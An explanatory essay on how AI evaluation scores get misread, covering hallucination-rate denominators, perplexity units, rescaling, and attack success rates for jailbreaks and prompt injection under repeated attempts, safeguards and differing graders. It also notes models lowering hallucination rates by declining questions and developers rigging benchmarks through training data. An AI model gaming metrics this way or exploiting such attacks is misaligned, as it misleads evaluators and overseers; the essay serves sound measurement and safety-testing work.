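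The bluffing measure can get worse when a model improves. Suppose the next release of model A answers 80 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 2. Its wrong answers have fallen from 30 to 18, but its bluffing rate has risen from 75% to 90%, because it bluffs on 18 of the 20 questions it still doesn't answer correctly.

Tests of harmful behaviour can also be ambiguous about the denominator. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and gives dangerous help with 20 of the other 50, its harmful response rate is 2% of all requests or 40% of the requests it answered.

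### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

AA-Omniscience is a widely reported test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It puts 6,000 questions on 42 topics to each model, without tools, and instructs the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the bluffing denominator:

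hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, gives the same definition. Accuracy, on the other hand, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so the two percentages on the same page have different denominators. A reader can convert one to the other:

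wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 - accuracy) × hallucination rate

The table below applies this to five models. The figures for Claude, Grok and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues. Those for the Gemini models come from press coverage and Artificial Analysis. The last column is calculated.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
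| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | 42% |

GPT-5 has a lower hallucination rate than either Gemini model but gave more wrong answers than both. A collector who labelled the middle column "share of answers that are false" would therefore rank these models in the wrong order, even though the figures are real.

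Some news reports have made that mistake, but Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains that 91% is how often the model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* also gets this right. The Decoder comes close, but it describes the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that would be 100% for every model, because the phrase leaves out questions the model declined to answer.

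*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". That definition must be wrong, because the article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the test's main measure, which is 100 times the difference between correct and incorrect answers, divided by the number of questions. If 88% of answers were incorrect, the score would be -34, while the 40% or so in the table above gives a score close to 13.

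More recently, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time". But the rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The article also lists the model among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which leaves at most 55%. Since 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%, the model was wrong on no more than 2.3% of all questions. The misreading makes a very good result look about half as good as it is. Five articles are too few to show how common such errors are, but two of the five used the wrong denominator for a metric that Artificial Analysis defines beside the results.

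### Models that decline to answer

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining the questions it would get wrong, or by hardly ever answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would be 0%. Its main score would also be 0, which Jackson and colleagues calculate would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

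No tested model went that far, but the current results show a milder version of the problem. LFM3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best main score (67) and the best accuracy (79%). The difference between those two numbers implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 57%. A leaderboard that copied only the hallucination rate would rank LFM3-1.7B far above Claude Fable 5.2.

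A rate of exactly zero is also worth checking because it may stand for missing data. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 0%. Jackson and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 36% and a main score of 4.8 for the same model, which imply wrong answers on 31.2% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. The cause is unclear, but a program that stored missing values as zero would produce this result, and would rank models without data first on any metric where lower is better.

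### Perplexity by tokens and by words

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 5 means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick between five equally likely options at each step. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*)

Here *L* is the model's total loss, a measure of its prediction error summed over the whole text, and *N* is the number of units in the text. Those units may be words or tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, which are often shorter than a word. Batzner and colleagues compared the two denominators for two models on the same text:

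| Model | Perplexity by tokens | Perplexity by words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

For each model, the total loss is the same in both columns, and only *N* differs. Both numbers are correct, but "perplexity 8.79" and "perplexity 5.47" look like results from two different models.

The ranking doesn't change here, because Llama has the lower perplexity either way. What does change is the gap: OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's by tokens but only 40% higher by words. This is because the models split text differently. The published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama and 1.05 for OPT, and the two measures are related by a power:

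perplexity by words = (perplexity by tokens)^(tokens per word)

Converting perplexity per token to perplexity per word raises it to the power of the number of tokens per word, so the order of two models can change only if they split the text differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-word text into 1,000 tokens and has a total loss of 2,000, while another splits it into 1,500 tokens and has a total loss of 2,400. The second model has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity per token (4.95 against 7.39) but the higher perplexity per word (11.02 against 7.39). The comparison by words is fairer because both models then have the same denominator.

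Mixing the two measures is riskier than choosing either one. Engineers often use perplexity to check how much a model has been degraded by compression, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. According to Batzner and colleagues, the scripts released with two compression methods calculate perplexity per token, while a popular general testing tool reports it per word and per byte. If an engineer compresses Llama-2-7B and measures 6.0 per token, the model has become slightly worse than the original, which scored 5.47. But if the engineer compares that 6.0 with a copied per-word figure of 8.79 for the original, compression will seem to have improved the model a great deal.

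### Rescaling to a common range

The usual way to put different metrics on one scale, from 0 to 1, is min-max rescaling:

rescaled score = (*x* - min) / (max - min)

If lower values are better, the collector subtracts the rescaled score from 1. The minimum and maximum used for rescaling can come from the metric's definition or from the lowest and highest scores in the table, and either choice can cause errors.

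The main AA-Omniscience score runs from -100 to 100, so Gemini 3 Pro's 13 becomes 113/200, or 0.565, on a scale from 0 to 1. A collector who assumed a range of 0 to 100 would get 0.13. Models with more wrong answers than right ones would get negative results, and many programs would change those to 0. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so the other 33 would be tied for last place.

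A wrong range can also disable checks that depend on it. Reuel and colleagues flag a result when two reports of it differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. Reports of 0.60 and 0.90 for the same proportion differ by 30% of the range, so they should be flagged. If the maximum were recorded as 100, they would differ by only 0.3% and would not be flagged. The error can also create false alarms. Two AA-Omniscience scores that are 8 points apart differ by 4% of the true range, but they would be flagged if the range were recorded as 0 to 100, because the difference would then be 8%.

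Some metrics, such as perplexity, have a minimum of 1 and no maximum. One of Batzner and colleagues' programs for importing results fills in the range for metrics it recognises and leaves it blank for others. Leaving it blank is better than guessing badly, but a collector who still wants a scale from 0 to 1 has to work out the range from the scores in the table.

A model's rescaled score then depends on which other models are included. Artificial Analysis colours its table of subject areas this way, with green for the highest score in each area and red for the lowest, so adding a model can change the colours of others. In the next example, models A, B and C have violation rates of 2%, 4% and 10%. The collector then adds model D, which has a rate of 0.8%, and either copies the rate correctly or misreads it as 80%.

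| Model | True violation rate | Score before D joins | Score with D copied correctly | Score with D misread as 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| B | 4% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| C | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.8% | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

One unit error has changed most of the scores. The safest model now ranks last, and C appears almost as safe as A even though it breaks policy five times as often. If B's next release had a violation rate of 5% instead of 4%, its score would be 0.96, up from 0.75 before D joined, so B would appear much safer when it had become slightly less safe. A real model with a violation rate of 80% would have the same effect on the scores of A, B and C. To compare rescaled scores from two editions of a leaderboard, a reader needs the minimum and maximum used in each, or preferably the original rates.

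## Variants: scores that share a name but come from different tests

Even original rates with the right direction and unit can mislead when they come from different variants of a test. Attack success rates are especially prone to this because testers choose how many attempts an attacker gets, which safeguards are running and who judges the result, yet use the same name for the score whatever they choose.

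### When attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use an invented medical trial to explain the problem. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to take these figures as estimates of survival among all such patients. The conclusion would not follow if the 65% were survival after two years and the 40% after three. Comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw.

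Their condition for a meaningful comparison has two parts:

- Conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the quantities that the rates estimate. Each quantity depends on what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test is meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries.
- Measurement validity: each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The prompts have to represent those harmful requests, and the grader has to recognise a success.

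As with inversions, a bigger test doesn't help. A very precise estimate of two-year survival is still not an estimate of three-year survival.

Their main example is a published study that compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. The study concluded that the first attack was more effective because it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for the second. But the testers collected 392 responses to each prompt for the first attack (eight at each of 49 settings) and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the grader, while for the second they collected one response per prompt.

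To find out how much of such a gap comes from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 100 harmful prompts to two sizes of Llama 2. They took 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for individual responses stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. When they instead counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

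Chouldechova and colleagues also reused 160 prompts from a large study of 17 attack methods. That study had reported a 31% success rate for the plain prompts on Llama 2 7B, with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a very random setting, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best attack method had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. Different graders judged the two sets of responses, which may explain part of the difference between 31% and 83%. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the effect of repetition may be larger or smaller on current ones. But for any model whose responses vary, more attempts make at least one success more likely.

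### How repeated attempts raise a rate

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *k* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance, the probability that every one fails is (1 - *p*)^*k*. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*

Suppose one system has a 5% chance of failing per attack attempt, and its developer reports the chance that it fails at least once in ten attempts, which is 1 - 0.95^10, or about 40%. Another system has a 10% chance of failing per attempt, and its developer reports that 10%. A table that lists both scores makes the first system look four times as easy to attack as the second, though its failure rate per attempt is half as high. Over ten attempts, the second system would have scored about 65%.

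Using the formula to convert published rates to a common number of attempts can give badly wrong results. The table below compares the formula's predictions with published results for prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The security company Gray Swan helped build both benchmarks.

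| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Published rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula gives too high a rate each time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 5% however often the attacker tried. Applied in reverse to the 63% rate at 100 attempts, the formula implies that a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeds about 1% of the time, but the published figure is nearly five times that. If attackers learn from their failures, the formula can instead give too low a rate.

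The number of attempts can also change which model comes first. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports tests of models that operate a computer through its screen. Without safeguards or extended thinking (a setting that makes the model reason at length before it acts), single attempts succeeded 35.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 19.0% against Sonnet 4.5. After 200 attempts the order reversed, with success in 85.7% of scenarios (12 of 14) against Opus 4.5 and 92.9% (13 of 14) against Sonnet 4.5. A difference of one scenario is weak evidence about the models themselves, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

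### Safeguards and reasoning settings

A single system card can contain half a dozen attack success rates for the same model on the same test. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested agents in a web browser with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. These are the results for the older Claude Opus 4.8, with the scenario counts converted to percentages:

| Setting | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of scenarios with any success |
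|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, with thinking | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| No safeguards, without thinking | 17.8% | 46.5% |
| Strongest safeguards, with or without thinking | 0.08% | 0.8% |

All of the figures are correct, although the highest is about 800 times the lowest. The rates without safeguards describe the bare model, and a researcher needs them to judge the effect of training. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always runs with safeguards outside such tests, so a company buying it needs the last row or something close to it.

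A table of scores needs to record which safeguards were on, not just whether any were. On its page about prompt injection defences, Anthropic gives an attack success rate for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. A yes-or-no column would put 7.6% and 1.4% in the same group, though the old safeguards barely lowered the rate.

Some safeguards are just written instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office work in which models were tested with and without a policy listing the actions that need the user's approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. With it, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 7.2% for Luna, so Luna now had the lower rate. Both gaps between the models are under one percentage point and could be due to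 chance, but chance is much less likely to explain why each model's rate fell by more than half. A collector who compared Sol's rate with the policy to Luna's rate without it would make Sol look more than twice as safe.

Reasoning settings are harder to adjust for because their effect can go either way. Thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, but in a coding test it cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03%. Thinking also changed the ranking of two models in the computer test from the Opus 4.6 card. At one attempt, Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 without thinking but better with it (28.0% for Opus 4.5 against 41.8% for Sonnet 4.5).

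Sometimes a developer combines results from different settings before publishing them. One table in the Opus 5 card shows how often models refuse malicious tasks on a computer. For the Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic averaged the results with and without thinking, but for Mythos 5 it used only those with thinking. A note under the table explains this, but a collector who copies only the rows will omit it.

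### Different prompts under one benchmark name

Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition that supplied them, and reported 27.0% for Sol. To a collector who took GPT-5.5's score from Anthropic's card and Sol's from OpenAI's, the rate would seem to rise from 20.8% to 27.0%, a clear decline in safety, even though Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the same attacks.

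The two companies may also have tested Sol with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. It also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the rest, because that model was included in the competition that produced the attacks.

Test builders often replace a test once models do too well on it. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% on an earlier version of the computer test, so Anthropic obtained a stronger automated attacker from Gray Swan. Against that attacker, the same model's rate was 28.0% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. A dashboard that plotted both versions as one line would make the model appear to have suddenly become much less safe, even though it hadn't changed.

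A prompt set can also be a poor measure of harm. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reused are supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering one would clearly have broken it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had singled out this category because more than 80% of the attacks in it succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the answers it counted as successful attacks may have been acceptable, as may the questions.

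### How the grader changes the rate

Let *a* be the true attack success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the grader detects, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be:

reported rate = *h* × *a* + *f* × (1 - *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. A grader judges about 80% of the responses from each correctly, yet it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it detects 76% of the first system's successes and counts 16% of its failures as successes, but detects 90% and miscounts 30% for the second. Therefore, neither using the same grader for every model nor publishing its overall accuracy guarantees a fair comparison.

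They also cite a real case in which the choice of grader reversed a ranking. A rule-based grader put the success rate of one attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT did the grading, the rates were 64% and 36%. Someone who collected both sets of figures without recording the grader could not tell which model was safer.

### One name, several models

A model's name can be as ambiguous as a test's. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists six models or settings with that name: main, main-mini, thinking, thinking-mini, thinking-nano and thinking-pro. Each can also change after release.

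OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two snapshots of ChatGPT's default model, one from 15 August and one from 3 October. The scores are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies, so higher is safer. The score rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. On extremism, it fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%. A table with a single row for "GPT-5" could hold either figure from each pair. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August scores do not mean that most ordinary conversations on these subjects went badly.

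Developers sometimes retest an old model for a new card, which gives that model two scores under the same name. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. Like Google, it advises against comparing the new results with scores from previous cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The scores in a single card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on some health tests on 22 September, because it had run them with the wrong configuration. Anyone who copied the scores between those dates should have recorded when they did so.

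### The two scores of LLaMA 65B

The best-known case of one model getting two scores on the same benchmark involves MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, covering 57 subjects. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, attributed the gap to how the testing software split text into tokens. Hugging Face ran three different programs on the same questions and reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

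The programs used slightly different prompts, but the main difference was in what they counted as the model's answer:

- The original program, from the researchers who created MMLU, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM, Stanford's testing software, let the model write its answer. If the most probable next word was something other than the correct letter, the model got no credit.
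- The Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. Those depend on the wording and length of each option as well as on what the model knows.

Hugging Face had used the Harness for its leaderboard, while Meta had adapted the original program. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
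|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

No single correction would convert one column into another, because switching from HELM to the Harness lowers LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon 40B's by about 4 but raises GPT-NeoX 20B's by nearly 8. Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 65B only with the Harness. Mixing columns distorts comparisons further. For example, LLaMA 65B's score from the Harness is almost 10 points below the smaller LLaMA 30B's score from the original program.

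Volunteers soon changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found problems that made MMLU scores hard to compare. Stanford responded with its own leaderboard, which uses standard prompts and publishes every prompt and prediction.

Batzner and colleagues keep both 63.7 and 48.8 in their collection as valid records, along with the details that explain the gap. This seems right, since neither number is a copying error. Medical researchers face a similar choice when one trial report gives several results for the same outcome. MMLU is an easy case because it has a fixed answer key. When a safety test relies on a grader, differences in grading can also make two testers' scores differ.

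### When pooling variants is reasonable

A collector who compared scores only when every setting matched would have very few to compare. Batzner and colleagues accept records with missing settings because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. A collector can also answer some coarse questions using scores from a mix of variants.

Scores from different variants of a test can still show which of two models is more resistant to attack, provided the gap between the models is wider than the differences between variants. In Anthropic's coding test, the highest attack success rate for Opus 5 in any setting was 0.56% of attempts, and the lowest for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Opus 5 therefore appears more resistant even if someone compares its results without safeguards to those of Opus 4.8 with them. In the browser test, however, the highest rate for Opus 5 was 4.30% and the lowest for Opus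 4.8 was 0.08%, so a careless choice of variants would make the older model look more resistant.

A mismatch is also harmless if it works against the conclusion. Anthropic notes that on Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Extra attempts can only raise a rate, so with equal attempts Opus 5's lead would be wider. If Sol had safeguards running, they also worked in its favour.

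The rate hardly matters for some purposes. If a regulator only wants to know whether a model can be made to leak private data, one confirmed success in any variant is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from most of their argument because its purpose is to find examples of bad behaviour rather than measure how common it is.

An average across variants is meaningful if the mix reflects how people use the model. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that comparing success rates across categories of harm, such as crime and adult content, is reasonable if the prompts reflect the requests users send, but not if somebody made up a list for each category. For the bare Opus 4.8 in the browser test, the average rate would be 28.8% if 80% of sessions used thinking and 20.5% if 20% did. Without usage data, a collector can't choose between these rates, and taking a plain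 average of the two settings means guessing that the split is even.

Average scores from different years are comparable only if the mix of single-attempt and multiple-attempt results stays the same. Suppose that every model in a collection has a 10% chance of failing per attack attempt in one year, and all the developers report single-attempt rates. By the next year every model has improved to 5%, but half of the developers now report the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, which is 40% by the formula above. The collection's average rises from 10% to 22.5%, even though every model's failure rate per attempt has halved. Using only the single-attempt results would leave half as many models in the second year but would correctly show the fall from 10% to 5%.

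## Composite scores and rankings

Dashboards also average scores from entirely different tests. If some of those tests count harm and others count safety, the average can put a less safe model first. In this invented example, model A beats model B on all three metrics:

| Metric | Better direction | A | B | A, oriented | B, oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | Higher | 97% | 95% | 97 | 95 |
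| Attack success rate | Lower | 10% | 40% | 90 | 60 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | 5% | 8% | 95 | 92 |
| Mean | | 37.3 | 47.7 | 94.0 | 82.3 |

A collector who averages the scores as published and sorts from high to low will rank B first, though attackers succeed against B four times as often as against A. Averaging the oriented scores puts A ahead by almost 12 points. Sorting the published means from low to high would also put A first, but only by luck, because harmless responses would then count against a model.

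### When reversed metrics change the ranking

Let *d* be A's oriented lead over B on one metric (negative if A trails) and *w* the weight of that metric in the composite. A's true overall lead is the weighted sum over all the metrics:

*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Reversing a percentage means subtracting it from 100. The 100 is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a lead of 30 becomes a deficit of 30. If the reversed metrics together contribute *R* to the true lead, the correct ones contribute *D* - *R* and the reversed ones now contribute -*R*:

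apparent lead = (*D* - *R*) - *R* = *D* - 2*R*

The ranking therefore inverts when the reversed metrics account for more than half of the true lead. In the example, each metric has a weight of one third, so harmless responses contribute 0.67 points, attack success 10 and refusals 1, for a true lead of 11.67. If a collector does not flip the last two metrics so that higher is better, *R* is 11 and the apparent lead is 11.67 - 22 = -10.33, which is the gap between 37.3 and 47.7.

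Reversing attack success alone inverts the ranking. Reducing its weight would barely help. If the other two metrics split the remaining weight evenly, the ranking still inverts when attack success counts for more than about 8% of the total. Reversing only the refusals would shrink A's lead to 9.67 but leave A in first place, so nobody would have much reason to look for the mistake.

Two models are most at risk of swapping ranks when their strengths on different metrics nearly cancel out. Suppose one metric contributes 6 points to model A's lead over model B and another contributes -5, for a true lead of 1. Reversing the first metric puts A 11 points behind, while reversing only the second keeps A ahead but inflates its lead to 11.

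### Averages, ranks and win rates

Some leaderboards count wins instead of averaging scores. A model's win rate on a metric is the share of the other models that it beats, and the leaderboard averages this over all the metrics. Averaging ranks produces the same order. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a proof that with *M* models:

mean win rate = 1 - (mean rank - 1) / (*M* - 1)

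Reversing a column reverses every comparison in it. Win rates and ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between models, so a model that beat 90% of the others then beats 10% of them, whether it led by 30 points or 0.3. The same condition for an inversion applies, with win rates in place of scores.

Neither method is always safer. This table shows what happens to A and B when a collector reverses different metrics:

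| Metrics reversed | Mean, A | Mean, B | Metrics on which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 82.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Refusals | 64.0 | 54.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Attack success | 67.3 | 75.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Attack success and refusals | 37.3 | 47.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Harmless responses and refusals | 32.7 | 24.3 | 1 of 3 |

When only attack success is reversed, its 30-point gap outweighs the other two gaps and the mean gives the wrong order, but A still wins on two of the three metrics, so counting wins gives the correct one. When the two metrics with small gaps are reversed instead, the mean gives the correct order and the count of wins does not.

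Counting pairwise wins is riskiest on tests where most models score about the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* lists results for 81 models on the social bias test and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Reversing those scores would barely change the average gap between two good models, but it would flip up to 3,240 pairwise comparisons.

Win rates offer some protection against cheating. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in a model's training data to reach first place. On MMLU, the median was 16 of the 57 subjects if the leaderboard used the mean and 44.5 if it used win rates. Their analysis assumes that higher is better on every metric, so it doesn't cover scores whose direction has been reversed. A reversal also changes the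 position of nearly every model in a column, rather than moving one model up as cheating does.

### Missing scores

If a program averages whatever scores it finds for a model, the result is the same as if the model had scored that average on every test with no score. This inflates the average of a model whose missing score is on a hard test.

The Center for AI Safety ranks models by their average on six tests, with lower scores being safer. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute made in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, which tests resistance to malicious use and prompt injection. Its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests. The last column below recalculates the averages for three of its rivals on the same five:

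| Model | Published average | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 54.1 |

Qwen's average makes it appear safer than Gemini and DeepSeek, but it did worse than both on the tests that all three took. Qwen has no score on one of the six tests. To stay ahead of Gemini across all six, it would have needed a score below 64.5 on that test, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low. If a program stored the missing score as a zero, Qwen would appear even safer, because its average would fall to 46.9 and it would move from fifth place to third.

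When higher scores mean safer behavior, recording a missing result as zero makes a model look less safe. The institute's copy of the HELM Safety results gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.00 on BBQ. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and the Future of Life Institute had listed the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.96. A failed run seems more likely than a model that never chose correctly. The printed average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70.

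Leaving the zero out was probably right, but it made the comparison uneven. Grok 4.3 has the same average of 0.87, but its average includes a poor 0.63 on BBQ. On the four tests where both models have usable scores, Grok averages about 0.935 and the other model 0.87. Mistral Large 3's BBQ score of 0.14 was also below chance, but it was counted and lowered the model's average from about 0.8 to 0.67.

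One remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from head-to-head results, so competitors don't all need to have taken every test. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) compared it with plain averages for ranking recommendation algorithms. As more results went missing, rankings by average quickly became less consistent, while the Bradley-Terry rankings were much more stable. The direction of each test must still be recorded correctly, because if a column is reversed, every win on that test is counted as a loss.

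### Counting a suite and its parts

The HELM Safety table also lists five benchmark scores and their average, so a program that collects every row can mistake the average for a sixth score. Including it doesn't change the mean of the HELM Safety scores, but it gives them extra weight when the program averages in scores from another suite.

AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, has its own average in the institute's report. GLM 5.1 scored 0.81 on HELM Safety and 0.94 on AIR-Bench, and Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 and 0.77. If each suite counts once, GLM leads 0.875 to 0.82. If the collector averages the five HELM benchmarks, the HELM average and the AIR-Bench average, Grok leads 0.86 to 0.83. Listing the five HELM benchmarks separately raises HELM's share of the total from a half to five sixths, and including their average as well raises it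 to six sevenths.

Reuel and colleagues store every score at a level in a hierarchy. A composite contains benchmarks, a benchmark contains subsets of questions, and each result has its own metric. A program can then use either a composite's overall score or the scores of its parts without confusing the two.

Overlap between suites is harder to remove. HELM Safety includes HarmBench, TrustLLM (a test suite for trustworthiness) includes jailbreak resistance, and the Center for AI Safety's average includes Agent Red Teaming. Anyone who combines these three scores is counting resistance to misuse three times, under different names.

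### How four published composites handle direction

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, produces AILuminate and describes it in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The table compares AILuminate with three composites mentioned earlier.

| Composite | Scale | Inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0 to 1, higher is safer | Five benchmarks | Plain mean |
| AILuminate | Poor to Excellent | Share of responses that break its standard | Grades relative to a reference model |
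| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | 0 to 100, lower is safer | Six benchmarks | Plain mean |
| AI Safety Index | F to A+ | 37 indicators, including four other composites | Expert grades, then means |

HELM Safety averages scores from five benchmarks, and higher is better on all of them because Kaiyom and colleagues use accuracy as the main metric for BBQ instead of the bias score, which is best at zero. They warn that the benchmarks don't cover every risk and that a high score can't establish that a model is safe.

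MLCommons converts violation rates into verbal grades, which makes the direction hard to mistake. But the grades are relative to a reference model, which combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and "Good" means competitive with the current state of the art. If the reference improves, a system's grade could therefore fall even though its violation rate hasn't changed.

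On the Center for AI Safety's index, by contrast, a lower average is safer. Even a careful collector could misread one of its six tests, which covers virology, because published definitions of it conflict. The Future of Life Institute describes the test as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, which would make a high score safe. The Center for AI Safety describes it as a measure of how useful models are in answering such questions, which makes a high score dangerous. The center's description fits the direction of the index, so the numbers are probably right and the institute's definition wrong.

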